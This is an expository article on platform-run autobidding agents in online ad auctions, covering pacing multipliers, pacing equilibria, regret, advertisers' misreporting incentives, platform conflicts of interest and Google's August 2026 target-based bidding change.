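# Platform-run bidding agents in online advertising: whether their bids settle into equilibrium, and whether black-box learning can get them there

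## How a platform bids on an advertiser's behalf

Search engines, social networks and many websites sell their advertising space by auction. Each time a person runs a search or opens a page, the platform holds an auction among advertisers and shows the winner's ad. Afiouni and Kroer (2026), in *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets*, write that a typical campaign involves thousands or millions of auctions. Nobody can price that many slots by hand, so a large and growing share of advertisers use an autobidder. This software agent, usually run by the ad platform, bids in every auction for an advertiser who has set a goal and a constraint.

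Autobidders compete with one another, so the price one pays for an ad slot depends on the others' bids, and they all keep adjusting their bids. Economists and computer scientists have therefore asked whether such a market reaches an equilibrium, a state in which no agent needs to change its bidding, or whether the bids keep cycling or wandering. They have also asked whether advertisers lose anything if the bids never settle.

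### What the advertiser enters and what the agent does

Google's *About Smart Bidding* groups four bidding strategies under the name Smart Bidding. Maximize conversions and Maximize conversion value need only a budget constraint, a cap on the advertiser's total spending over a period. The agent then buys as many conversions (sales, sign-ups or whatever else the advertiser counts) or as much conversion value as the budget allows. Target CPA, for "cost per action", also takes an average price per conversion. With the 10-dollar target in Google's *About Target CPA bidding*, some conversions will cost more and some less, and the agent aims for 10 dollars on average. Target ROAS, for "return on ad spend", takes a ratio. In the example from Google's *About Target ROAS bidding*, a shoe shop that wants 5 dollars of sales for each dollar of advertising enters 500%. Both amount to a return-on-spend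 target, the minimum value an advertiser wants per dollar spent, on average over all auctions.

Budgets also apply on average. A campaign with a return target may spend up to twice its average daily budget on a single day, but Google will not charge more than 30.4 times that budget over a month. Because all these constraints apply to totals, an agent can offset an expensive slot with several cheap ones, and most of the theory builds on this flexibility.

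*Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) divides the agent's job into three tasks. The agent predicts what each slot is worth to the advertiser, for instance the chance that a click will lead to a purchase. It forecasts how many slots will come up and what they will cost. Then it chooses bids that get the most value within the constraint. Google's agents base their predictions on signals such as the person's device, location and search terms, and the time of day. *Explaining Smart Bidding*, by the trade journalist Rijo (2026), gives an example in which the target is 50 euros per conversion. A click with a 4% chance of converting is then worth bidding up to about 2 euros, and one with a 1% chance is worth 50 cents.

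Theorists mostly take the predictions as given. Paes Leme and colleagues assume that the agent knows every value and price exactly and that the same slots recur in each period, so only the bids change. This removes much of what makes the real job hard, but it also means that any instability in the model must come from the bidding itself.

### First-price and second-price auctions

The highest bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. If the top two bids are 10 and 7, the winner pays 10 under first-price rules and 7 under second-price rules.

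The difference matters because in a second-price auction a bidder's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. A bidder that has no constraints and wants to maximize value minus payment can therefore do no better than bid its true value. Bidding lower could only lose it slots that were worth their price, and bidding higher could only win it slots that cost more than they are worth. Auction theorists call such auctions truthful.

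Platforms use both first-price and second-price auctions. Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, according to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru et al., 2024). In November 2021 it did the same for the content, video and games parts of AdSense, its programme for selling ads on other people's sites, but did not change search or shopping, according to *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Li and Tang, 2022). Afiouni and Kroer name LinkedIn and X among the platforms that run repeated second-price auctions with budget control.

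### The two optimization problems

The agent bids in auctions $t = 1, \dots, T$. In auction $t$, the slot is worth $v_t$ to the advertiser, and the highest bid from anyone else is $d_t$. Let $x_t$ be 1 if the agent wins the slot and 0 if it does not. Under second-price rules, a winning agent pays $d_t$.

A utility maximizer is an agent whose goal is the most value minus payment. With a budget $B$, it faces the problem

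$$\max_{x}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-d_t)\,x_t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t\,x_t\le B.$$

A value maximizer is an agent whose goal is the most value its constraint allows, with no credit for money left over. With a return-on-spend target $r$, it faces

$$\max_{x}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}v_t\,x_t \quad\text{subject to}\quad r\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t\,x_t\le \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t\,x_t.$$

*Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (Yang, Kumar and Kroer, 2026) studies both problems, which together cover most of the literature. For a target of 2 dollars per conversion, $v_t$ is the expected number of conversions and $r$ is 0.5 conversions per dollar. As Li and Tang emphasize, neither problem contains the agent's own bid. The agent only decides which slots to buy at prices set by other bidders.

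Economists usually model buyers as utility maximizers, so the use of value maximizers needs an explanation. Paes Leme and colleagues say there is no consensus on why the objective is so common, but they suggest a few reasons. An advertiser can check total spending against total conversions, but checking that an agent maximized value minus payment would require knowing the outcome of every bid it did not make. A simple ratio also lets advertisers compare returns across search, television and print, and businesses tend to judge marketing departments by the same ratio.

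Many advertisers set both a budget and a target, and in that case the real products can depart from the model. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign with a target of 10 dollars per conversion that keeps hitting its budget limit and has been paying 5. A value maximizer with both constraints should behave this way, because when the budget is the tighter constraint, it buys the cheapest conversions and pays less than its target. Since 17 August 2026 Google's agents have steered such campaigns, in most campaign types, towards the stated 10 dollars unless the advertiser lowers the target. On a budget of 1,000 dollars that means about 100 conversions instead of 200. Google's reason is predictability, since results used to swing whenever an advertiser changed its budget. The two problems above are good models of these products, but the platforms don't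 have to solve them exactly.

### One multiplier for every slot

In second-price auctions, an agent bidding on millions of different slots needs only one number to set its bids. Paes Leme and colleagues illustrate this with four slots. They first divide every value by the return-on-spend target, so that the constraint becomes "total payment must not exceed total value". The slack is then total value minus total payment.

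| Slot | Value to the advertiser | Highest rival bid | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 0.50 |

If the agent bids its true values, it wins slots 1 and 2 (counting the tie on slot 2 as a win), for a total value of 8 and a payment of 7, which leaves a slack of 1 in the constraint. If it multiplies every value by 7/6, its bids become 3.5, 5.83, 8.17 and 7, and it wins the first three slots. Total value and total payment are then both 15, so there is no slack left. Slot 3 costs 8 and is worth only 7, but the surplus from slot 1 covers the loss.

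The factor 7/6 is a multiplier, the single number by which an autobidder scales its estimated value of every ad slot to get its bid. Any multiplier above 8/7 and below 2 would have worked equally well in this example. At 2 or above, the agent would also win slot 4 and overspend by 6.

One number is enough because of what it does to the order of purchases. An agent with multiplier $m$ wins a slot when $m v_t > d_t$, that is, when the slot's value per dollar exceeds $1/m$. Raising $m$ lowers that threshold, so the agent works down the list from the best bargain to the worst, which is also how one would fill a knapsack when every object can be cut into pieces. The same conclusion follows from the optimization problems directly. Attach a penalty $\mu \ge 0$ to each unit by which the constraint is broken and ask which slots are still worth having:

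$$\text{budget:}\quad v_t-d_t-\mu d_t\ge 0 \iff d_t\le \frac{1}{1+\mu}\,v_t$$

$$\text{return target:}\quad v_t+\mu\,(v_t-d_t)\ge 0 \iff d_t\le \Big(1+\frac{1}{\mu}\Big)v_t$$

Each right-hand side is a constant times the value, and an agent that bids that amount wins exactly the slots it should. Under a budget, the constant lies between 0 and 1 because the agent has to lower its bids to stay within the budget. Under a return target (with values scaled as above), it is at least 1 because the agent uses up its slack by bidding more than a slot is worth.

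This method falls short of the optimum only when the next slot on the list does not quite fit. Yang and colleagues show that the loss is at most the value of a single item, which is negligible over a million auctions and disappears in the limit where each slot is a tiny part of the total. Feldman and colleagues (2007) proved an older, much weaker guarantee in *Budget Optimization in Search-Based Advertising Auctions* for an advertiser who places the same bid on all its keywords. One well-chosen bid secures at least half of the best possible result, and a random mixture of two bids secures about 63%. Paes Leme and colleagues note that this uniform bidding does far better than its proven minimum in practical instances.

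The argument fails in first-price auctions, because the winner pays its own bid. Take the same four slots. An agent with one multiplier $m$ now pays $m$ times the value of everything it wins, so the constraint forces $m$ down to 1 and the agent wins slots 1 and 2, worth 8. An agent free to bid separately on each slot could bid 2, 5 and 8 (ties again counting as wins) and get a value of 15 for a payment of 15. Those bids correspond to multipliers of 2/3, 1 and 8/7, so no single multiplier can produce them. *Autobidding with Constraints* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, 2019) proves that, in general, the simple bidding formula is optimal if and only if the auction is truthful. Li and Tang observe that uniform scaling nevertheless remains popular in first-price auctions.

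### Finding the multiplier by feedback

The right multiplier depends on prices the agent does not know in advance, so the agent has to find it by trial and error. Pacing means adjusting the multiplier over time so that the constraint holds.

For a return target the logic is short. Write $U(m)$ for the slack at multiplier $m$, with rivals' bids held fixed. Up to $m = 1$ the slack can only grow as $m$ rises, because every slot the agent adds costs less than it is worth. Past 1 every added slot costs more than it is worth, and the slack shrinks. Total value never falls as $m$ rises. The best multiplier is therefore the highest one at which the slack has not gone negative, and the agent can look for it by raising $m$ when there is slack and lowering $m$ when there is a violation. Engineers call devices of this sort PID controllers and use them to regulate heating and cooling, among much else.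 In the version that Paes Leme and colleagues analyse, the multiplier moves at a speed equal to the slack:

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=U(m(t)).$$

This rule keeps the advertiser's constraint on average, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose the multiplier always stays between 0 and some bound $K$. Then

$$\frac1T\int_0^T U(m(t))\,dt=\frac1T\int_0^T \frac{dm}{dt}\,dt=\frac{m(T)-m(0)}{T},$$

$$\left|\frac{m(T)-m(0)}{T}\right|\le\frac{K}{T}.$$

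The average slack over a period of length $T$ is within $K/T$ of zero, so it approaches zero as the period grows. The upper bound $K$ is needed only to show that the agent does not leave slack unused. Overspending is limited even without it, because an agent with a multiplier of 1 or less never pays more than a slot is worth. The slack therefore cannot be negative at such a multiplier, and a multiplier that is above 1 cannot drop below 1.

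The proof holds whatever the rivals do, even if the multiplier never settles. A multiplier that swings between 1.1 and 1.9 forever passes the test as well as a constant one. An advertiser whose monthly report shows the target was met knows that the controller works, but not whether the market has settled or whether the same money could have bought more.

Budgets have an analogous rule, which Balseiro and Gur proposed in 2019 and which Aggarwal and colleagues describe. The agent bids $v_t/(1+\mu_t)$, observes its payment $c_t$ (zero if it lost), and compares it with the average allowance $B/T$:

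$$\mu_{t+1}=\max\{0,\ \mu_t+\eta\,(c_t-B/T)\}.$$

Spending above the allowance raises $\mu$ and lowers the next bid. The step size $\eta$ is usually about $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the agent stops bidding if the money runs out. Platforms run more elaborate versions. Afiouni and Kroer describe a plan that spreads the budget over the campaign and a controller that keeps spending close to it. They cite LinkedIn and Twitter as having documented systems of this general type.

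### Pacing equilibrium

All of this takes the view of one agent. A market is at rest only if every agent's multiplier is right at once, given all the others. Conitzer, Stier-Moses and colleagues (2017), in *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets*, gave this state its formal definition for budgets, after a method several companies already used: a factor between 0 and 1 that scales all of a bidder's bids. A pacing equilibrium is a set of fixed multipliers, together with a division of the slots, that meets four conditions:

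- only the highest bidder for a slot receives it, and tied bidders may share it;
- every slot that attracts a positive bid sells in full;
- no advertiser spends more than its budget;
- an advertiser with money left over has a multiplier of 1.

The last condition requires each advertiser to use the highest multiplier its constraint allows, which rules out the case in which everyone bids almost nothing and stays within budget. The same four conditions define equilibrium in first-price auctions, with the winner paying its own bid. The spend map is the function that gives each advertiser's spending for every combination of multipliers. Where no bids tie, an equilibrium is a combination at which every advertiser spends no more than its budget, and exactly its budget if its multiplier is below 1.

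Li and Tang define a similar autobidding equilibrium for return-on-spend targets. Each multiplier lies between 1 and some large cap, no advertiser pays more than the (scaled) value it receives, and any advertiser whose multiplier is below the cap pays exactly that value. In the four-slot example, a multiplier of 7/6 meets these conditions, but the market is in equilibrium only if the rivals' bids of 2, 5, 8 and 12 also come from multipliers that meet them.

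Li and Tang construct a market in which, whatever rule breaks ties, no set of multipliers is a Nash equilibrium (a state in which no bidder gains by changing its own bids alone). If the definition lets tied bidders share a slot, an equilibrium always exists, for both budgets and return targets. Real auctions don't split an individual ad slot, but Li and Tang suggest that rivals could produce the right shares by moving their multipliers slightly up and down around the equilibrium. Multipliers might therefore move a little even in a market at equilibrium in this sense.

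Whether agents that adjust their multipliers step by step reach such a state is a separate question that depends on how the agents compete.

### Regret

An advertiser cares less about equilibrium than about whether its own agent did well. Regret measures this. It is the gap between what an agent got and the best it could have got in hindsight against the same competing bids. For a value maximizer,

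$$\text{Regret}=\max_{x}\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_t x_t-\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_t x_t^{\text{actual}},$$

where the maximum runs over all sets of purchases that meet the constraint at the prices $d_t$ that actually occurred. For a utility maximizer, $v_t-d_t$ replaces $v_t$. If the four slots above came up in every period and the agent went on bidding its true values, it would collect 8 a period against a possible 15, and its regret would grow by 7 each period without end. Theorists call that linear regret. The aim is regret that grows more slowly than the number of auctions, so that the loss per auction shrinks towards zero.

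The budget rule achieves this aim when the values and prices in each auction are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Its regret then grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. After a million auctions, that is on the order of a thousand auctions' worth of value, or a tenth of a percent.

Regret is a limited measure when every bidder is a learning agent, because its benchmark, the hindsight optimum, holds the rivals' bids fixed. If the agent had bid differently, prices would have changed and the rivals' controllers would have adjusted their own multipliers.

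### Learning without the structure

The methods above rely on the auction being second-price and the constraint being a sum over auctions. Black-box learning means learning to bid from observed outcomes, without building in the auction rules or the form of the constraint. It is attractive where the simple formula fails, as in first-price auctions, or where an agent does not know the rules.

One version of the bidding agent uses a generic learning algorithm, which tries bids from a list, records the value and payment that follow, and shifts towards the bids that have done well for slots of similar value. Computer scientists call this a contextual bandit, and they have a variant for problems with a budget. Aggarwal and colleagues report that, for first-price bidding, this approach has a proven regret bound that grows like $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ auctions, while methods that use the problem's structure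 can achieve roughly $\sqrt{T}$ if they see enough of the competing bids. For a million auctions, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000.

The other version is a trained neural policy, a network that takes in the state of the campaign, such as the remaining budget and time and recent prices, and outputs a bid. Designers train it beforehand on past auctions or in a simulator, commonly by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that led to good results. The policy can learn patterns that nobody specified, but it generally has no guarantee under conditions unlike those of its training. The boundary with the structured methods is blurry in practice, because a network that outputs a multiplier to scale every value already has part of the theory built in.

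### Prices that other agents set

Every tool so far has treated $d_t$, the highest rival bid, as an external input. In an autobidding market, $d_t$ is another agent's value times that agent's multiplier, which is also changing.

Suppose that, in the four-slot example, the rivals' controllers all have slack and raise their multipliers by a tenth, so that their bids become 2.2, 5.5, 8.8 and 13.2. With its multiplier at 7/6, the agent now loses slot 3 because it bids only 8.17 there. It keeps slots 1 and 2, which are worth 8, and pays 7.7. Since it has slack again, its controller raises the multiplier. At about 1.26 the agent wins slot 3 back, but it then pays 16.5 in total for slots worth 15, which breaks its constraint, so its controller has to lower the multiplier. While the rival held slot 3, the agent's rising bid set the price the rival paid. That reduces the rival's slack, so the rival's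 controller lowers its multiplier, and the prices facing the agent change again. Each controller responds correctly to what it observes, but its adjustments change the prices the others face.

Yang and colleagues point out that neither of the standard ways of analysing a lone bidder fits this situation, because the rivals are the same kind of agent, often run by the same platform, each trying to satisfy its own advertiser. One assumes that the rivals' prices come from a stable random source, which is the condition for the $\sqrt{T}$ guarantee. The other assumes that an adversary chooses the worst possible prices, in which case no bidding algorithm can avoid linear regret.

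## Why a platform and its advertisers would want bids to settle

A pacing controller meets its advertiser's constraint on average even if its multiplier swings forever, but supporters of equilibrium have other reasons to want bids to settle. Spending and prices become predictable, controllers stop reacting to one another's adjustments, and forecasts stay valid. Each advertiser also gets a multiplier it could not improve on, given everyone else's bids.

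### Predictable spending, results and forecasts

Afiouni and Kroer (2026), in *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms*, describe two ways a budget controller can fail. If it bids the advertiser's full value at every opportunity, the budget may run out early, and the advertiser misses later slots that are worth as much or more. If it holds back too much, some of the budget stays unspent, so the advertiser gets less value and the platform earns less revenue. The right multiplier lies in between, but it depends on the rivals' multipliers. A platform therefore has to understand the equilibrium of the whole market, not just each controller separately, to predict whether the system will be stable, whether it will spend the budgets and how much revenue it will bring in.

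Li and Tang add a reason that concerns advertisers. The total value a campaign delivers is an advertiser's clearest sign of whether it works. If that value swings because rivals' controllers are still adjusting, the advertiser may cancel a good campaign too early. This risk is separate from any value lost to the swings themselves.

Forecasts also depend on stable bids. Google's bid simulator and Performance Planner estimate what a different target or budget would bring an advertiser, and any such estimate requires an assumption about competing bids. Last week's prices are a fair guide to next week's if those bids have settled, but if they are cycling, the estimate depends on which part of the cycle the data came from. When Google changed how its own agents bid in August 2026, it warned in *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* that forecasts might be inaccurate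 for two weeks.

Economists who study advertisers' choices rely on the same assumption. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) assumes that the agents quickly reach a new equilibrium whenever an advertiser changes its instructions. Without this assumption, there is no definite answer to what an advertiser would get with a different budget.

A settled market can still be hard to predict, because second-price markets may have several equilibria. Li and Tang give an example with two slots and two advertisers that have return targets. Advertiser 1 values slot A at 2 and slot B at 1, and advertiser 2 values A at 1 and B at 2. If both multipliers are 2, each advertiser wins the slot it values more and pays 2. If advertiser 1 has a multiplier of 2 and advertiser 2 has a multiplier of 1, then advertiser 1 wins both slots (B on a tie) and pays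 3 for a value of 3, and advertiser 2 wins nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria, and so is the reverse of the second, in which advertiser 2 wins both slots.

In simulated markets, Li and Tang often found a large gap between an advertiser's outcomes in its best and worst equilibria. Advertisers fairly commonly won nothing in one equilibrium and a lot in another. The gap seemed to shrink as markets got thicker, but in large realistic markets the results were sensitive to the estimated values instead.

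Li and Tang also found that a platform's A/B tests have unpredictable biases in second-price markets. These tests give a new feature to a random part of the platform's users or advertisers and compare the results with the rest. The biases arise because bidders behave differently when half the market has the feature than when everybody or nobody has it. So even when equilibrium lets a platform make forecasts, they can be wrong.

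### Whether the equilibrium multiplier is the best one

In second-price auctions, a single multiplier is enough for an advertiser to buy the best set of slots against fixed rival bids. Afiouni and Kroer note that under standard models a second-price pacing equilibrium is therefore also a Nash equilibrium. No advertiser could gain by choosing a separate bid for each slot while its rivals' bids stayed fixed.

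In a first-price auction, an advertiser can sometimes gain by departing from the pacing equilibrium. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2023) gives an example, with amounts multiplied by 100 here. Two advertisers, each with a budget of 50 dollars, compete for two blocks of slots. Each values a different block at 100 dollars and the other at 50. At the pacing equilibrium both multipliers are 1/2, so each advertiser bids 50 on its favourite block and 25 on the other, wins its favourite and spends its whole budget. But the rival bids only 25 for that block, so an advertiser could bid 26, still win it and keep 24 dollars.

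Bid shading means bidding less than a slot is worth to the bidder in order to pay less for it. A pacing equilibrium rules out saving money this way, because an advertiser with budget left over must have a multiplier of 1, which means it bids its full value.

Who loses depends on what the advertiser wants. A utility maximizer would like to have the 24 dollars, but a value maximizer gains nothing from them here because they are not enough to win the second block as well.

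Afiouni and Kroer explain that a first-price pacing equilibrium is better understood as a market equilibrium. In the example, each block costs 50 dollars, and if the advertisers take those prices as given, neither wants to buy anything else. The equilibrium prices are unique and can be computed efficiently. Second-price pacing gives each advertiser a best reply, but it sometimes has several equilibria, which can be hard to compute. So a platform that wants one predictable outcome has reason to prefer first-price auctions, while advertisers who want a multiplier they can't improve on have reason to prefer second-price auctions.

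### What an advertiser can check

Even in a second-price auction, the advertiser can check that its agent met the target, a property that Paes Leme and colleagues call credibility, but not whether the agent used the best multiplier.

In the four-slot example, the agent that bids true values returns 1.14 dollars of value per dollar spent, while the best agent returns 1.00. The advertiser could not tell from its account that the first agent missed another 7 dollars of value. A met target is therefore weak grounds for trust, because the agent could still be losing value through poor predictions, a slow controller or a deliberate choice by the platform.

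Setting a target cost per conversion does protect the advertiser against one kind of abuse. Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*, model a platform that can revise its rules after seeing the bids, for instance by raising the reserve price (the lowest price it will accept). They find that if the advertiser sets such a target, the platform can credibly commit to the rules it announced. The reason is clearest when the target is the binding constraint. The platform then collects the target times the number of conversions, so a higher reserve price cannot raise the average payment and may reduce the number of conversions.

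This protection is weaker when the budget binds instead. The platform then collects the budget however many conversions it delivers.

### Misreporting to one's own agent

An equilibrium multiplier is at best the right one for the constraint the advertiser entered, and the advertiser might do better by entering a different constraint. Alimohammadi and colleagues show this with an example in which two value maximizers, each bidding with a single multiplier, compete for four slots in second-price auctions.

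| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

Suppose advertiser 1 has a budget of 20, advertiser 2 has a budget of 49, and both declare their budgets truthfully. With multipliers of 0.7 and 0.91, advertiser 1 wins slots 1 and 2, worth 42.1, and pays 19.11. Neither agent can afford more, because adding slot 3 would take advertiser 1's spending to 41.86, and adding slot 2 would take advertiser 2's to 63.

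If advertiser 1 declares a budget of 10, it can no longer pay 19.11, so the agents must reach a different outcome. With multipliers of 1 and 10/46 (about 0.22), advertiser 1 wins slots 1, 2 and 3, worth 72.1, and pays 10. Advertiser 2 pays 20 for slot 4. It cannot also buy slot 3, because advertiser 1 now bids 30 for it and the total of 50 would exceed advertiser 2's budget by 1. By declaring half its money, advertiser 1 gets 71% more value and pays about half as much.

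The gain depends on which equilibrium the agents reach. The better outcome is also an equilibrium when advertiser 1 declares its true 20. Alimohammadi and colleagues state that it is the only equilibrium when advertiser 1 declares 10, but multipliers of 0.54 and 1.1 also meet their conditions and leave advertiser 1 with only slot 1. The example therefore proves only that a false report can lead to a better result.

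It still fails Alimohammadi and colleagues' strict test. An auction passes only if the worst equilibrium after an honest report is at least as good for the advertiser as the best equilibrium after any other report. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, instead compare the two worst equilibria or the two best. On either comparison, an advertiser with a target cost per conversion does not gain by reporting a lower target in second-price auctions. Their proof does not cover budgets, and when every agent uses a single multiplier, it covers only two advertisers.

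Li and Tang's example has more than two, and it traces the agents' path from one equilibrium to the next, so it is clear which one they reach.

1. Advertiser 0 shares slot 1 with advertiser 1. Advertiser 0 asks for a lower cost per conversion, so its controller lowers its multiplier.
2. Advertiser 1 cannot take all of slot 1 without breaking its own target, so its multiplier falls too, and that sets off the same reaction in advertiser 2.
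3. Advertiser 3 pays less wherever those three set its prices. It now has slack, and its multiplier rises.
4. Advertisers 1 and 2 pay more wherever advertiser 3 sets their prices, so they have to give up their least profitable purchases. Advertiser 2 gives up its share of slot 2 to advertiser 1, and advertiser 1 gives up part of slot 1 to advertiser 0.
5. Advertiser 3 takes some of slot 2, and advertiser 1 makes up for it by taking back a little of slot 1.

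Advertiser 0 ends with more value than it started with, even though it asked for a stricter target. At the old equilibrium it could not have gained by changing its own bids alone, so the gain came from changes in the other advertisers' bids. Li and Tang therefore call the truthfulness of second-price auctions illusory in these markets.

First-price auctions discourage misreporting better if every agent uses a single multiplier. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that value maximizers then have no reason to misreport a budget or a target. The result no longer holds if agents can set a separate bid for each slot. It also doesn't rule out other manipulations, such as splitting a campaign into several with different constraints. In either type of auction, advertisers gain less from misreporting when competition is intense for every slot, because rivals then value the slots in much the same way.

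The result also depends on advertisers not caring about leftover money. Feng and colleagues study first-price auctions where they do care. In their example with two blocks, the agent doesn't shade bids, but an advertiser can achieve the same effect by understating its budget. If it declares 25 dollars instead of 50, it still wins its favourite block, at a price of 25 dollars, and its surplus rises from 50 dollars to 75.

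The rival has the same temptation, and Feng and colleagues prove that no pair of declared budgets in this example is stable. The agents have an equilibrium for every pair, but at least one advertiser would always gain by declaring a different budget. In markets where the declared budgets are stable, liquid welfare (total value, with each advertiser's contribution capped by what it is able to pay) is at least half of the maximum possible.

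### The platform's conflict of interest

The platform predicts what each slot is worth, runs the bidders, writes the auction rules and collects the payments. In a second-price auction, it could therefore earn more by raising the losing bid. If the top two bids are 10 and 7, raising the 7 to 9 brings in another 2, and the loser still pays nothing. Li and Tang note that both sellers and bidders in second-price auctions have an incentive to depart from uniform multipliers.

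A platform may also care which equilibrium the market reaches. In the market with slots A and B, it earns 4 when each advertiser wins its favourite and 3 when one advertiser wins both, so on these two slots alone it seems to share the advertisers' interest in the even split. But the same advertisers' bids may also set prices for other slots that neither of them wins. Li and Tang show that a very high multiplier for one advertiser can then raise total revenue, even though the other wins nothing.

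A platform can give up revenue by accepting an equilibrium with a single price for each slot. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) compares revenue in the first-price pacing equilibrium with what a seller could earn by charging each buyer a different price. Suppose a slot can be divided. Buyer 1 values it at $10 and has a budget of $6, and buyer 2 values it at $4 and has a budget of $4. A seller who can set separate prices earns $7.60 by selling 60% of the slot to buyer 1 for $6 and the rest to buyer 2 for $1.60. With a single price, the seller can earn at most $6, which is also the revenue in the pacing equilibrium.

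The equilibrium provably earns at least half of what separate prices could earn, and no method with one price per slot can guarantee more. When campaigns start on different dates and the platform recomputes the equilibrium every day from the remaining budgets, the guarantee drops to a quarter.

A platform can charge every buyer the same price and still earn at least half its potential revenue, which is good news for the platform. Advertisers have less reason to be reassured, because the platform has an incentive to price each buyer separately to capture more of the rest, and if it runs the bidding agents, it already has the values and budgets it would need to do so.

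The theorem also assumes that buyers declare their true budgets. In the example, buyer 1 could declare a budget of 4 dollars instead of 6 and get the whole slot for 4 dollars, which would cut revenue by a third.

### Google's bidding change of August 2026

Google's recent change to its agents shows how predictability, advertisers' results and the platform's revenue can diverge. The rollout ran from 17 to 27 August 2026 (Schwartz, 2026, *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27*). It affects campaigns that have a target and are limited by their budget. In Google's example, a campaign with a target of 10 dollars per conversion had been paying 5, and the agent now steers it towards 10.

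The change covers Search, Shopping and Travel campaigns, as well as Performance Max and Demand Gen, which run across several of Google's channels. Hotel and Display campaigns already worked this way, and app campaigns and two kinds of video campaign keep the old behaviour.

According to Google's pages, the auction has not changed, budgets still apply, and campaigns that aren't limited by their budgets bid as before. Google does not change advertisers' targets. An advertiser that wants to keep paying 5 dollars can lower its target to 5 or switch to Maximize conversions, which has no target. Google provided a tool for lowering targets from 6 July.

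Google's stated reason, predictability, has some merit. Under the old rule, an advertiser that raised its budget had to buy more expensive conversions, so its average cost per conversion rose from $5 towards $10. Under the new rule, the average stays close to $10 whatever the budget, which makes it much easier to forecast what a larger budget would buy. But the rule does this by making smaller budgets buy less, not by making larger budgets buy more. Value maximizers are therefore worse off unless they change their settings.

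Advertisers complained on these grounds. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Makes Changes To Bidding For Campaigns Limited By Budget* (2026) predicted in early July that the update would cost them more money. *Bid controls shrink as ad measurement breaks* (Rijo, 2026) explains more precisely that total spending does not rise, but the same money buys fewer conversions. Many advertisers had entered the target as a limit or an aspiration, but an executive at Measured, which sells advertising measurement, warned that Google would "treat that number as an instruction" (Rijo, 2026, *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs*).

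The same article describes an asymmetry. When a podcast host asked Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison to advertisers, whether the change would help a campaign paying 125 dollars against a target of 100, she said it would not. She explained more generally, in Search Engine Land's *Google explains what advertisers should expect from Smart Bidding changes*, that the target becomes the main way to control efficiency even when the budget limits a campaign.

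Google says that the change will not directly increase anyone's spending. That is true of a single campaign, because the budget still caps it, but Google's revenue could rise anyway. A campaign that buys 100 conversions instead of 200 leaves slots for other advertisers to buy, and an advertiser whose results get worse may raise its budget, which is one of the steps Google recommends. Both effects are plausible, but they don't show that Google made the change to increase its revenue.

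The first data fit what Google said would happen. Campaigns limited by budget lost a 20% surplus in return on ad spend within three weeks, according to figures from smec, an advertising technology vendor (Rijo, 2026). At one British homeware retailer, the cost per click rose from about 17 pence to 27 pence in a week. A single retailer is weak evidence, because seasonal competition or another change by Google could also have raised the cost, and the gradual rollout left no clean date for comparing before and after.

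The smec team also reported that some advertisers the change did not apply to had raised their return targets, which makes their agents bid less. If the change caused both the price rise and the higher targets, then new instructions to one group of agents altered the prices and bidding of advertisers outside that group.

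## The view that simple rules reach equilibrium when they use the market's structure

Each controller's adjustments change the prices the others face, but several groups of researchers have proved that simple rules still reach a pacing equilibrium when the market has certain properties. First-price auctions with budgets always have these properties, and the main difficulty there is what happens when two bids tie. For second-price auctions, the proofs need an extra condition, roughly that a rival who pushes up an advertiser's prices must also take slots away from it. These results cover budgets but not return-on-spend targets.

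### What a bidding rule can rely on

If an agent's spending could respond to the multipliers in any way at all, a rule that only watches spending would have little to work with. Auctions are more regular than that:

- An agent that raises its own multiplier while its rivals stand still never spends less. It keeps the slots it had and may win others.
- If all agents scale their bids by the same factor, each agent's spending changes by that factor, because the same agents win the same slots and every price moves in proportion.
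- A budget has a shadow price, the amount by which one more dollar would improve the advertiser's result. This is the penalty $\mu$ in the bidding formula from the first section, so an agent has only one number to find.
- At equilibrium, an agent with a multiplier below 1 spends its whole budget.

The search is also narrower because the winner never pays more than its own bid. An agent therefore spends at most its multiplier times the total value of all the slots. If an advertiser has a budget of 4 dollars and the slots are worth 10 dollars in total, any multiplier below 0.4 would leave part of the budget unspent, so the agent can rule it out.

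The list does not cover how an agent's spending responds to its rivals' multipliers, which differs between the two formats. In a first-price auction, a rival that raises its bid can take slots from an agent but cannot change what the agent pays for the slots it keeps, so the agent's spending can fall but not rise. In a second-price auction, the rival's bid may set the agent's price, so the agent's spending can also rise.

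### One item, two budgets, and a convex program

Consider two advertisers who can share one item, such as a day's supply of one kind of ad slot. The item is worth 10 dollars to A, who has a budget of 4 dollars, and 8 dollars to B, who has a budget of 3 dollars. Under first-price rules, the equilibrium price is 7 dollars. A's multiplier is 0.7 and B's is 0.875, so both bid 7 dollars. A buys 4/7 of the item for 4 dollars, and B buys 3/7 for 3 dollars. At a lower price, at least one advertiser would have money left over despite a multiplier below 1. At a higher price, the two together could not afford the whole item.

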